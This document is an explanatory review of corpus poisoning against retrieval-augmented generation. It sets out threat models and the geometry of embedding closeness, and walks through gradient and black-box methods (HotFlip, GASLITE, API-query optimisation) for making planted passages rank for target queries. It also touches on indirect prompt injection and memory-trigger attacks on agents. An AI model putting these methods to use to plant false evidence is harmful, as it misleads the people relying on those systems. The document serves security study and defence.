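# Poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation: closeness to the query and agreement between documents

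## How a RAG system selects and reads documents, and where an attacker can intervene

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using documents as well as its training. A search component, the retriever, fetches documents that resemble the question from a collection, the corpus. The language model then receives the question together with these documents as context and writes its answer. Developers use RAG to give a model material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, and have built it into search engines, office assistants and coding tools.

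Anyone who can put a document into the corpus has some influence over the system's answers. Corpus poisoning is the practice of adding documents to change what the system retrieves or answers, without retraining any model. For the attack to succeed, the retriever has to fetch the poisoned document, which depends on how close the document is to the question in a numerical space. The model then has to repeat the document's claim, even though other retrieved documents may contradict it. An attacker may try to achieve this with one document or with multi-document consensus, in which several retrieved documents support the same claim, whether or not their sources are independent.

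### One question through the pipeline

OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* uses the example question "When did we go to the moon?" Before anyone asks it, the system prepares the corpus. It cuts each file into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding. By default, OpenAI's passages are 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each overlaps the next by 400, so almost every sentence of a long file appears in two passages. The retriever ranks passages rather than whole files. If a passage contains one relevant sentence among text about something else, its embedding reflects the other text too. Most research on poisoning starts with short passages and treats each as a document.

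When the question arrives, the system embeds it too, using either the same model or a partner model trained alongside it. The retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the documents and keeps the k most similar documents, called the top-k. In OpenAI's example, a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 has a similarity score of 65%, although it shares no word with the question. A sentence about Neil Armstrong scores 43%. A remark about eating a moon cake scores 28%, though a comparison of keywords alone would have ranked it first.

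The system then adds only the top-k results to the model's prompt, so the model receives a few pages of text even when the corpus holds several million documents. Experiments often set k to 5. OpenAI's search returns at most 10 results unless the developer asks for more, and OpenAI's file-search tool adds at most 20 passages to the context by default.

Deployed systems often add steps to this process. OpenAI's search can rewrite the question before embedding it, turning a request for the height of the main office building into "primary office building height". An attacker's document then has to be close to the rewritten query rather than the one the user typed. The search can also combine the embedding ranking with a keyword ranking. Formal models of RAG in the security literature mostly omit these steps.

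### Measuring closeness

Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question has the embedding q = (3, 4) and two documents have the embeddings a = (4, 3) and b = (12, 5). The dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

q · a = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24

q · b = 3 × 12 + 4 × 5 = 56

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares, which comes to 5 for q, 5 for a and 13 for b:

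cos(q, a) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

cos(q, b) = 56 / (5 × 13) ≈ 0.86

So the dot product ranks b first and cosine similarity ranks a first. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and a is closer in direction to q. b ranks first on the dot product because it is longer. In many systems, the two measures don't differ. OpenAI, for example, scales its embeddings to length 1, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*, and at that length the two measures are equal. If a retriever uses the dot product without this scaling, both the length and the direction of a document's embedding can raise its rank.

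A document's embedding adjacency is its closeness to the target queries in this space. A new document enters the top-k only if it is more similar to the question than the k-th best document already in the corpus. That threshold is high for the moon question in a corpus with hundreds of pages on the Apollo programme, but it may be very low for a question about a village football club. Attackers who cannot read the corpus cannot calculate the threshold, and Chang, Bao and colleagues conclude in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that the practical course for them is to maximise similarity.

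### Who can add documents, and what they cannot do

The operator of a RAG system chooses the retriever, the model and the model's standing instructions, but other people may be able to add documents to the corpus. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists editors, indexers, third parties and internal contributors among them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) considers people who edit Wikipedia, publish fake news or run malicious websites, as well as insiders with access to a company's private collection. It cites an estimate, which it calls conservative, that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025) adds Reddit comments, open-source software documentation and customer-service records as possible routes. If the corpus is a mailbox, an attacker can add a document by sending an email.

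Attackers usually cannot remove or change the original documents. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) represents the poisoned corpus as D′ = D ∪ D_poi, the original documents plus the attacker's. The true documents therefore compete with the false ones, first for a place in the top-k and then for influence on the answer. Adding documents is the standard case, although a wiki editor can overwrite a true sentence until somebody restores it, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one attack that edits relevant documents. The attacker also cannot change the weights of the retriever or the model, normally cannot read the corpus, and adds very little to it; Ben-Tov and Sharif give one passage in 100,000 as an illustration.

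Attackers differ most in what they know. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to query it. Papers on RAG apply these terms to single components, so two "black-box" results may concern attackers of quite different strength. The white-box attacker of Zou and colleagues can inspect the retriever's parameters but knows nothing about the language model, and their black-box attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever. The black-box attacker of Chang and colleagues cannot inspect the embedding model either, but can send it any text and get the embedding back, and so can measure how similar each draft is to the query.

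Attackers can often get white-box access to a retriever without breaking into a system, because many retrievers are public. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of one small embedding model by February 2025, and at the time of their count seven of the ten best-performing retrievers were open source. An attacker who guesses which of them a system uses can study an exact copy. Researchers also use white-box tests to find out how badly a retriever can fail against the best-informed attacker.

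An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the questions users will ask. The attacker may know the exact wording of the target question, only its subject (anything about a certain politician, say), or almost nothing. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider it more realistic that the attacker knows only the subject, because people phrase the same question in many ways. This case is harder for the attacker because one document has to lie close to many queries, including some the attacker has never seen.

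### The two conditions

According to Zou and colleagues, an attack must meet two conditions. The poisoned document must rank in the top k for the target query (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads that document (the generation condition).

A document can be close to a query without supporting the answer an attacker wants, and vice versa. Suppose someone wants a RAG system to give the false date of 1971 for the first moon landing. A page about how often children ask when people went to the moon, and why quiz shows like the question, is very close to the query and will probably reach the top-k. But the page contains no date, so nothing in it would lead a model to answer 1971. The history of a cheese shop might mention that the founder opened it in 1971, the year of the first moon landing. A model with only this text to go on might well answer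 1971, but the text will hardly ever be retrieved, because the embedding of a page about cheese is far from that of a question about the moon.

Experiments support both halves of the example. When Zou and colleagues used the bare target question as the poisoned document, the retriever fetched it every time, but the model gave the false answer for only 3% of questions in one of their datasets. Chang and colleagues found that, in 11 standard search collections, natural queries never retrieved malicious text that hadn't been adapted to the retriever. Making a document easier to retrieve can also make it less likely to produce the false answer, because the words that bring it closer to the question take up room and may make the claim less clear.

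Whether a text meets the generation condition depends on the model as well as the text. A model that learnt the date 1969 in training may still give it whatever the cheese shop's history says, while another model may repeat the date in the history. Zou and colleagues define the condition by whether the model gives the false answer when the poisoned document is its only context. They expect a document that passes this test to be more likely to produce the false answer alongside other documents too. That is plausible, but passing doesn't guarantee success beside four documents that give the right date. An attack can also succeed without any single document passing the test, since two documents might each be harmless alone and lead to a false conclusion only when the model combines them.

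Other works define success differently, so their claims of it need careful reading. Arzanipour and colleagues count a poisoning attack as successful once at least one poisoned document is retrieved, which is only the retrieval condition. Ben-Tov and Sharif set the attacker two goals, visibility and informativeness. Visibility corresponds to the retrieval condition. Informativeness requires only that the document contain the attacker's message, which the model may still ignore.

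### Two neighbouring attacks

Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, and its effects are stored in the model's weights. To attack a RAG system this way, an attacker has to tamper with the training of a retriever or a language model, often one that a large company released. Corpus poisoning doesn't change the weights and takes effect when the system answers a question. It can begin to work as soon as the system has indexed the poisoned document. Removing the document can undo the attack, although OpenAI warns that search results may include a deleted file for a short time. NIST makes the same distinction by whether the attacker controls training data or the resources a model takes in at runtime.

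Indirect prompt injection is harder to distinguish from poisoning with false evidence because it also reaches the model through retrieved text. A poisoned document about the moon landing states a wrong year as fact, whereas an injected one contains instructions, for instance to recommend a certain product or forward a file. Injection works because language models receive instructions and data through one channel and can treat data as instructions. Both attacks depend on retrieval, so experiments on getting injected text into the top-k are evidence about the retrieval condition for both. Once retrieved, a command succeeds if the model follows it. False evidence has to prevail against whatever else the model has read or learnt, so agreement between documents could help it succeed. A wrong year looks like a correct one, and Zou and colleagues add that commands are easier to detect.

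Official classifications differ on this border. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks, lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses as three separate entries in its 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker first intervenes, which puts 42 of the 64 attack papers in their survey under knowledge poisoning. That figure includes papers whose planted documents carry commands, so it overstates the amount of research on false evidence.

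### What the attack success rate counts

The usual measure of the whole attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. If an attacker picks M questions and a false answer for each, then

ASR = (questions answered with the chosen falsehood) / M.

Attack success is counted per question, regardless of how many documents the attacker used for it. Zou and colleagues used 100 questions with short factual answers for each dataset, had a language model choose a wrong answer to each, and counted a success whenever that answer appeared anywhere in the system's output. This method also counts outputs that mention the wrong answer only to reject it, but when they read the outputs themselves, their success rates were within eight percentage points of the automatic ones. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework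 for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), by late 2026 the field had settled on this kind of scoring, which checks the output for each question against a wrong answer fixed in advance.

The ASR alone doesn't show how often a poisoned document was retrieved or how often the model then gave the false answer. Suppose a poisoned document reaches the top-k for 80 of 100 questions and the model gives the false answer to 60 of those 80. The ASR is 60%, the same as if the document had reached the top-k for only 60 questions and the model had given the false answer every time. An operator would want to repair the retriever in the second case, but would also have to look at the model in the first. Zou and colleagues therefore also report how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned and how many of the poisoned documents the retriever found.

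The evidence therefore has to show what makes a RAG system retrieve a document and what makes the model repeat that document's claim in its answer.

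## Theory: why one document can be close to many queries

An attacker who knows only the subject of the target questions needs a document that lies close to many queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif worked out where such a document should lie while developing GASLITE, their method for generating poisoned passages.

### From top-k thresholds to the average query

Let ε be the similarity that a document must exceed to enter the top-k for a target query q. The attacker wants a poisoned document whose embedding p maximises the number of target queries for which q · p > ε.

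The attacker can't calculate that number without reading the corpus, and it is also hard to improve step by step. A small change to the document usually takes it past no threshold at all, so the count stays the same and gives no sign of whether the change helped. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore replace the count with the sum of the similarities, which rises whenever the document moves closer to the queries overall. For n queries, the sum simplifies:

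q₁ · p + q₂ · p + … + qₙ · p = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) · p = n × (q̄ · p)

Here q̄ is the mean, or centroid, of the query embeddings. However many queries there are, the attacker now has to find a document whose embedding has the largest possible dot product with this one vector. The objective no longer includes the thresholds, which were the only part that depended on the corpus, so the attacker needs only the embedding model and some sample queries. A sample is enough because the mean of a few dozen queries on a subject is usually close to the mean of all queries on it, including those the attacker has never seen.

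The algebra is exact, but replacing the count with the sum assumes that a high average similarity will take the document past many thresholds. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this by recording both quantities while GASLITE improved its passages. The closer a passage came to the centroid, the more unseen queries had it in their top 10. Their further claim that fully maximising the objective guarantees a place in the top-k is too strong, as a small example shows.

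### Three queries and one document

In a simple example, three queries have embeddings of length 1 in one plane, at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Each query has one honest document, and their similarity is 0.90. The honest documents' embeddings are tilted about 26 degrees out of the plane, each directly above its own query, because a real document contains much that the question doesn't mention. The attacker adds a document whose embedding has length 1 and lies in the plane at 20 degrees, the direction of the queries' centroid. Its similarity to each query is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

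| Query | Its honest document | Attacker's document |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 20° | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 40° | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The attacker's document ranks first for all three queries, which none of the honest documents could do. The honest document above the middle query, for instance, scores only 0.85 on the outer two.

If the queries are instead at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the new centroid direction is 40 degrees. An attacker's document placed there still scores 1.00 on the middle query but only 0.77 on the outer two, where the honest documents now rank above it. At 20 degrees it would score 0.94, 0.94 and 0.50 and rank first for two queries, although its average similarity would fall from 0.84 to 0.79. So the document that maximises the objective doesn't always rank first for the most queries. No document of length 1 can rank first for all three, since it would have to lie within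 26 degrees of two queries that are 80 degrees apart, so the attacker needs a second document to cover them all.

The example's threshold of 0.90 is strict. Pathak and Sharma (2026) found in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that a cosine of about 0.68 was enough to enter the top 10 in a corpus of 100,000 documents embedded with BGE-large, an open embedding model. At that threshold, the document at 40 degrees would reach the top-k for all three spread-out queries.

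### The spread of the target queries

When all embeddings have length 1, the highest average similarity any document can reach equals the length of the queries' centroid. That length is 0.96 for the narrow set of queries above and 0.84 for the wide one. It shrinks as queries spread because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when added. For 100 queries at right angles to one another, it is 0.10, so no single document can be close to them all.

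This limit follows from the geometry alone, and an attacker can calculate it from sample queries before writing any documents. Consistent with this limit, Ben-Tov and Sharif found in experiments that attacks needed more documents when the target queries varied more in meaning. Questions about one politician are therefore easier to target than the full range of queries people type into a search engine.

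### The length of the document's embedding

If the retriever ranks by dot product without scaling embeddings to unit length, the attacker can also deal with the wide set of queries by making the document's embedding longer. Doubling the length of the embedding at 40 degrees doubles its scores, so 0.77 becomes 1.53 and the document ranks first for all three queries again, though an 18% increase would have been enough. Under cosine similarity, the change would have no effect.

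Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that, in theory, a document with a long enough embedding would be retrieved for any query. This holds only for queries whose embeddings are less than 90 degrees from the document's, because beyond 90 degrees the dot product is negative and a longer document embedding makes it more negative.

An attacker can't directly set the length of a text's embedding, but some models still allow long embeddings. On Contriever, a retriever used in many poisoning studies, GASLITE's passages reached an average dot product of 3.45 with their target query, while passages that simply included the query's wording reached 1.41. Across the dot-product models, longer embeddings were associated with more successful attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif could not explain why Contriever allows such long embeddings when mMPNet, another dot-product model, limits them.

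A longer embedding vector can raise a document's rank under dot product because of how the dot product is calculated. The broader finding that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable is a correlation across nine models, four using dot product and five using cosine similarity. The models also differ in architecture and training. For example, Contriever was the only one not trained on MS MARCO, the collection of real search queries and web passages used in the test, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that this contributed to its weakness.

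### Anisotropy

Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Many embedding models are anisotropic, meaning that their embeddings cluster within a cone, so even unrelated texts look similar. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared search queries with unrelated toxic statements and found an average cosine of 0.02 for the model MiniLM and 0.69 for E5. E5 was also consistently easier to attack. Among the models that measure similarity by cosine, attacks tended to succeed more often on the more anisotropic ones.

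It isn't obvious why anisotropy should help an attacker, because it raises the scores of honest documents too. A simple model suggests one reason. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and a component a along a direction that all texts share, while the rest of it points in a direction of the text's own. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of about a². A document that lies exactly along the shared direction has a cosine of a with every query, which is higher because a is below 1. An honest document can beat it only if its own part matches the query's own part with a cosine above

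a / (1 + a)

In a nearly even space with a = 0.1, an honest document needs a match of only 0.09 to score as high as the central document. With a = 0.8, unrelated texts score 0.64 and the central document scores 0.80, so an honest document needs a match of 0.44. Relevance has less effect on the score because the shared component makes up so much of every embedding.

This model's weak point is that it treats the quality of legitimate matches as fixed. A well-trained retriever may compensate for a narrow cone by producing better matches within it, and E5 was the best of the nine retrievers at ordinary search.

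*MemPoison* (2026) reports the same pattern for an attack on the long-term memory of AI agents, in which the attacker's record is meant to be retrieved whenever a query contains a chosen trigger phrase. Triggers optimised on other models tended to work better when the target's embedding model was more anisotropic. However, the embedding models it compares, including E5 and MiniLM, come from families that Ben-Tov and Sharif had already tested, so the two findings are less independent than they look. Neither study changed only the anisotropy of a single model, so the link is still a correlation with a plausible explanation.

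### Hubs

A hub is an item whose embedding is unusually close to those of many different queries. Hubs occur even without an attacker. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009) counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. They showed that these counts become very uneven as the number of dimensions rises, with a few points appearing in many neighbour lists, and that this is an inherent property of high-dimensional space.

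Text retrieval has the same unevenness. In a test reported in *HypRAG* (2026), a retriever searched 100,000 MS MARCO passages for 6,980 queries, and 74.3% of the passages were not in the top 10 for any query. The top-10 lists had only 69,800 places in total, so at least 30% of the passages had to be left out. The rest were left out because other passages appeared in the lists repeatedly.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, explain why points near the centre become hubs. In a cloud of random points with total variance V (the sum of the variances in all dimensions), the squared distance from a point to the centre averages V, while the squared distance between two points averages 2V because both vary. A point is therefore typically about 71% as far from the centre as from another point. In a few dimensions, distances vary so much that most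 points still have some neighbour closer than the centre. In many dimensions, distances vary little relative to their size, so the centre becomes closer than any neighbour. In simulations, this almost never happened with 10 dimensions but could happen for every point with 1,000.

For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, their theorem requires that the number of dimensions with substantial variance be large compared with the logarithm of the number of points, and that no single direction dominate the variance. This second condition does not contradict the finding that anisotropy helps attackers, because the word is used in two senses. Ben-Tov and Sharif call a space anisotropic if random texts have a high average cosine, which means that the whole cloud sits to one side of the origin. Li and colleagues mean that the cloud is stretched more in some directions than in others. A cloud can have either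 property without the other, and the two may affect an attack in opposite ways.

The argument also works for cosine similarity. On all three models they measured, Li and colleagues found that an embedding is on average 0.23 or 0.24 more similar to the central direction than to another embedding. In the simple model above, this average gap is a − a², which cannot exceed 0.25, so these models are close to the worst case. *Balance Act* (2023) supports the general picture with a theorem that, of two points from a symmetric distribution on a sphere, the one closer to the mean direction is more likely to be a hub.

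Real corpora, though, consist of many topics rather than one symmetric cloud, and their common centre may fall in a region that none of the topics occupies. Li and colleagues found that the advantage of the overall centre faded as they enlarged a corpus from 100 to 100,000 documents. When they divided it into clusters of about 100 documents, the centre of a cluster remained the nearest point for more than 74% of embeddings under cosine similarity, whatever the size of the corpus. Pathak and Sharma also found only a weak effect of the overall centre. They considered a document placed exactly on each of 10,200 queries and counted how many reference queries would retrieve it. Documents on more central queries tended to be retrieved by more reference queries, but the rank correlation was only 0.21. Crowding in the immediate neighbourhood appears to matter more than distance from the overall centre.

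An attacker can make a hub far stronger than any that occurs naturally. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) does this for images and audio, using nearly the same target as GASLITE, the mean of a sample of query embeddings. In one of their tests, the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102 of 25,000 queries, and a manufactured one was the top result for more than 21,000. They scale each query embedding to length 1 before averaging, which keeps longer embeddings from pulling the mean towards themselves. This also makes sense when scores are dot products, because the length of a query embedding multiplies every document's score equally and doesn't change their order.

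Images are easier to adjust than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes by whole words. Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by inserting vectors directly, for example into public datasets that include embeddings. An attacker who can only add text has to find words whose embedding lands near the target, and the geometry doesn't guarantee that such words exist.

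### Choosing several documents

The attacker needs two documents to cover the queries at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. A document at 20 degrees ranks first for the queries at 0 and 40 degrees, and a document at 80 degrees ranks first for the query at 80 degrees. With thousands of queries, the attacker has to decide which queries each document should target.

A document covers a query if it would pass that query's threshold. An attacker who can add ten documents wants the ten that together cover the most queries. This is a form of the set-cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten documents from 1,000 candidates.

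Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that the retrieval problem is as hard as set cover even when the attacker may choose any vectors, but their proof has a gap. They represent the items to be covered as perpendicular queries, set every threshold to 1 and let one document score 1 on several queries. A document vector of length 1 can't do this, because the highest score it can reach on both of two perpendicular queries is 0.71. The comparison with set cover still holds for an attacker who chooses from a fixed list of candidates.

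A common shortcut for set cover is to pick the candidate that covers the most queries, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on. This greedy method needs the thresholds, and hence the corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif use k-means clustering instead, which needs only the queries. It divides them into as many groups as there are documents to add, keeping the distances within each group small, and the attacker aims one document at the centroid of each group. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two queries is

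|q − q′|² = 2 − 2(q · q′)

so queries that are close together are also similar, and each group has a long centroid that one document can serve well. Given the three spread-out queries and two documents, k-means pairs two neighbouring queries and leaves the third on its own, which is the best solution.

Clustering is only an approximation because it ignores the thresholds. If a query has few good honest documents, a poisoned one could reach its top-k from some distance away, but k-means treats that query like any other. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the methods in simulations that placed vectors exactly at the chosen positions. k-means did better overall, even though the greedy method had the advantage of using information about the corpus. For some models, the greedy method was ahead by about 0.5% when the attacker could add fewer than 100 documents. The greedy method could place documents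 only at the positions of queries, not between them, which may be why it usually did worse.

### Texts that contain the query

An attacker who expects a particular question can also include its wording in the poisoned text. The rest of the text then carries the false claim, and one might expect it to pull the embedding away from the question. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, propose an explanation for why such texts stay close, which they call orthogonal augmentation. Let f(q) be the embedding of the question and f(q + p) the embedding of a text made up of the question and some further content p. If f(q) and f(p) are nearly perpendicular, they argue, then

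f(q + p) ≈ f(q) + v, where v · f(q) ≈ 0

The added content shifts the embedding at right angles to the question's embedding. Taking the dot product of both sides with f(q) shows that the question's dot product with the longer text is about the same as its dot product with itself. The added content can be on the same topic as the question. Two batches of medical exam questions were about 70 degrees apart on average, although all of them concerned biology.

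The conclusion follows if the shift is perpendicular to the question, but that premise is an observation about certain retrievers. It is slightly surprising, because if a retriever simply averaged the embeddings of the two parts, and these were perpendicular and equally long, the shift would be at 135 degrees to the question. Xian and colleagues measured average angles of 92 to 99 degrees on Contriever and on MedCPT, a retriever for biomedical text. On Contriever, the angle came closer to 90 degrees as the added text became less similar to the question, as their account predicts. MedCPT showed no clear trend, and even the least similar texts in its test were far from perpendicular to the questions. The reported dot products between the question and the shift are also slightly positive, which is inconsistent with the measured angles, since angles above 90 degrees should give negative dot products.

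Under cosine similarity, even a perpendicular shift lowers the score, because it lengthens the embedding without increasing its dot product with f(q). If v is as long as f(q), the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. Retrievers that scale every embedding to length 1 can't produce a perpendicular shift, because moving between two points on a sphere always involves some movement back towards the centre. On the five cosine models that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, texts that combined an unrelated statement with the query had average cosines of 0.60 to 0.88 with that query.

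Even a reduced similarity may be enough, because honest documents are often not very close to the questions they answer. Xian and colleagues found that the five best documents for a medical question lay about 70 degrees from it on Contriever (a cosine of 0.34) and 41 to 53 degrees on MedCPT. How much similarity an attacker needs depends on the model. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, an average cosine of 0.64 on Arctic put the combined text in the top 10 for 90% of queries, while 0.88 on E5 did so for only 59%, because honest documents also score higher on E5.

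## Experiments on retrievers alone: how easily a document can be made to rank

The theory gives a position where a poisoned document should lie, but an attacker needs actual text that lands there. Experiments are needed to show how close text can get. Most of the experiments below measure only whether the retriever returns the poisoned document, and no language model reads it.

### Word substitution guided by gradients

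Early attacks on text retrieval mostly edited a passage so that it ranked higher for one or a few queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, added new passages instead, and showed that a passage optimised on one set of queries could rank highly for queries the attacker had never seen.

Their method starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time, trying to raise the passage's average similarity to the sample queries. Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would take too long, so the method first estimates the effect of each replacement from the retriever's gradient, which describes how the similarity responds to small changes in a token's vector. If g is the gradient at one position, and e_old and e_new are the vectors of the present token and a candidate, then

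change in similarity ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

The estimate takes little compute but is rough, because swapping a word is not a small change. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, found that the gradient identified the best replacement only 9% of the time. The method therefore uses the estimate to draw up a shortlist, measures the real similarity for each candidate, and keeps the best. After thousands of steps, the passage is usually a string of unrelated words, with a few related to the subject of the queries. Computing the gradient requires the retriever's parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

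Zhong and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions, a question set with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. One 50-token poisoned passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of unseen queries on Contriever, but for at most 1% on the other four retrievers. With 500 poisoned passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, all five retrievers returned a poisoned passage for at least half of the queries.

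Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the published code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table shows the share of unseen Natural Questions queries with a poisoned passage in the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
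| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR (several datasets) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR (Natural Questions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reproduced most of the results. The exception is Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO. It is much easier to attack than the original paper reported. They suspect a typing error in that paper, but got no reply when they wrote to ask. A single misprint can't be the whole explanation, since their figures for this retriever were higher than the original ones in all six settings they compared.

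They also cut the time needed to make a passage from four hours to 15 minutes by comparing it with the mean of a batch of queries rather than with each query in turn. The two objectives are equal for dot products, so it makes sense that average success rates stayed about the same. Results with a single passage varied more from run to run, however.

Passages made for one retriever hardly ever worked on another. In most pairings that Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas tried, the success rate was 0.0%. Passages did work on new subjects when the retriever stayed the same. Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages for Contriever on Natural Questions and added them to a corpus of financial texts. At least one of the passages ranked in the top 20 for 94% of the questions on those texts.

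Later methods search for replacements more systematically. Su and colleagues' method considers every position in the passage at each step, whereas the older method picks one at random. On ANCE, one of its passages reached the top 20 for 80.9% of Natural Questions queries, against 65.7% for the older method. Both rates are far higher than the 1.0% in the table, probably mostly because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of only 10,000 passages, though the set-up also differed in other ways, such as shorter passages. Adding honest documents to a corpus can only raise the similarity that a poisoned one needs to rank, so success rates from small samples are a poor guide to full-sized systems.

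### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE with nine retrievers on the full MS MARCO corpus of 8.8 million passages. GASLITE also uses gradients, but it can change several tokens in each round, and it checks candidates as text. This check mattered because a retriever splits text into tokens before embedding it. The older method often produced token sequences that changed when they were written as text and split again, and those passages lost much of the similarity they had gained.

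Each GASLITE passage began with a fixed harmful statement, followed by 100 optimised tokens. An attack counted as successful for a query if at least one such passage reached the top 10.

In the easiest setting, the attacker knows the exact query and adds one passage for it. Across about 50 queries, the harmful statement alone never reached the top 10. Appending the query's wording to the statement put the passage in the top 10 for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. GASLITE's passage ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers. It also reached the top 10 for every query on three newer embedding models, two of them built on large language models.

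In the second setting, the attacker knows only the subject of the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight concepts that recur in MS MARCO queries, such as Harry Potter. For each concept, they optimised passages on half of the queries and tested them on the other half. With ten passages, at least one reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over the concepts, on six of the nine retrievers. At least one reached the top 100 for almost every query on every retriever. Filling the passage with sample queries works fairly well for a single known query, but here it failed on every retriever except Contriever.

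They also simulated a perfect attack by placing vectors at the centroids of the query groups, without finding text that would produce those vectors. GASLITE's real passages achieved most of what these ideal vectors did. For queries on one concept, having to use real text therefore weakens the attack only a little, and the attack is still limited by how widely the queries are spread.

In the third setting, the attacker has 25,000 sample queries on many different subjects, and the passages are tested on about 7,000 other queries. A single passage did not reach the top 10 for any of the test queries. With 100 passages, the attack succeeded on 5% to 20% of them for most retrievers.

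Of the three settings, the concept setting is the most informative about practical risk. Someone who wants to discredit a politician or sell a phone rarely knows the exact wording of the queries and does not need to appear in answers on unrelated subjects. Ten passages are about 0.0001% of a corpus of 8.8 million, so an operator who watches for unusual volumes of new text would be unlikely to notice them. The concept setting also separates strong retrievers from weak ones, which the known-query setting no longer does. The main advantage it gives the attacker is a sample of real queries on the subject, though Ben-Tov and Sharif report that synthetic queries can be used instead.

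### The usual test retriever is the weakest

On Contriever, a single GASLITE passage reached the top 10 for every unseen query on a concept. Su and colleagues used a cruder attack that chose replacement words without using the gradient. One passage still reached the top 20 for 80% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, compared with 31% on ANCE and under 2% on the DPR model trained on those questions.

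An attacker may not need sample queries. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas instead aimed poisoned passages at clusters of unpoisoned documents in two small corpora. Poisoning 0.01% of the corpus, about six passages in the larger one, gave success rates above 80% on Contriever and Contriever-MS. The same attack had little effect on the DPR models or on Dragon+, a more recent retriever.

The length of the embeddings is probably the main reason. In that experiment, Contriever's embeddings of honest passages had an average length of 1.69, while those of poisoned passages averaged 8.51, about five times as much. Dragon+ also ranks by dot product, but its embeddings of poisoned passages were only 8% longer than those of honest ones. Zhong and colleagues also ranked Contriever's embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The attack's success rate with 50 passages fell from 99.4% to 0.0%,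 while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 49.8%. This is close to a causal test, but it somewhat overstates the protection cosine similarity gives, because the passages had been optimised for the dot product and an attacker who expected cosine similarity would have made different ones.

Training also seems to matter. Contriever-MS was less vulnerable than Contriever in most of the reruns but still easier to attack than ANCE or DPR, so extra training on MS MARCO doesn't remove the weakness. Many studies of complete RAG systems, including that of Zou and colleagues, use Contriever, so a high retrieval rate in one of them may be due as much to the retriever as to the attack.

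### Attacks through an embedding service

Many companies rent their embedding model from a provider that keeps its parameters private, so an attacker can't compute gradients. Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need them if the provider lets anyone embed text. Their method samples many short additions to the malicious text, embeds each version, and shifts the next round of sampling towards the words that brought the text closest to the query. Targeting one query took up to 150,000 requests and cost $0.21 with OpenAI's small embedding model.

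In these experiments, the attacker knows the query and adds a single text targeting it. With ten or fewer extra tokens, the text reached the top 5 almost every time in seven of the 11 search collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder to attack, but success typically passed 80% with about 15 extra tokens. On a collection of financial questions, the attack succeeded for every query against seven of eight embedding models and for 90% of queries against OpenAI's. The larger and newer models were no safer than the small ones.

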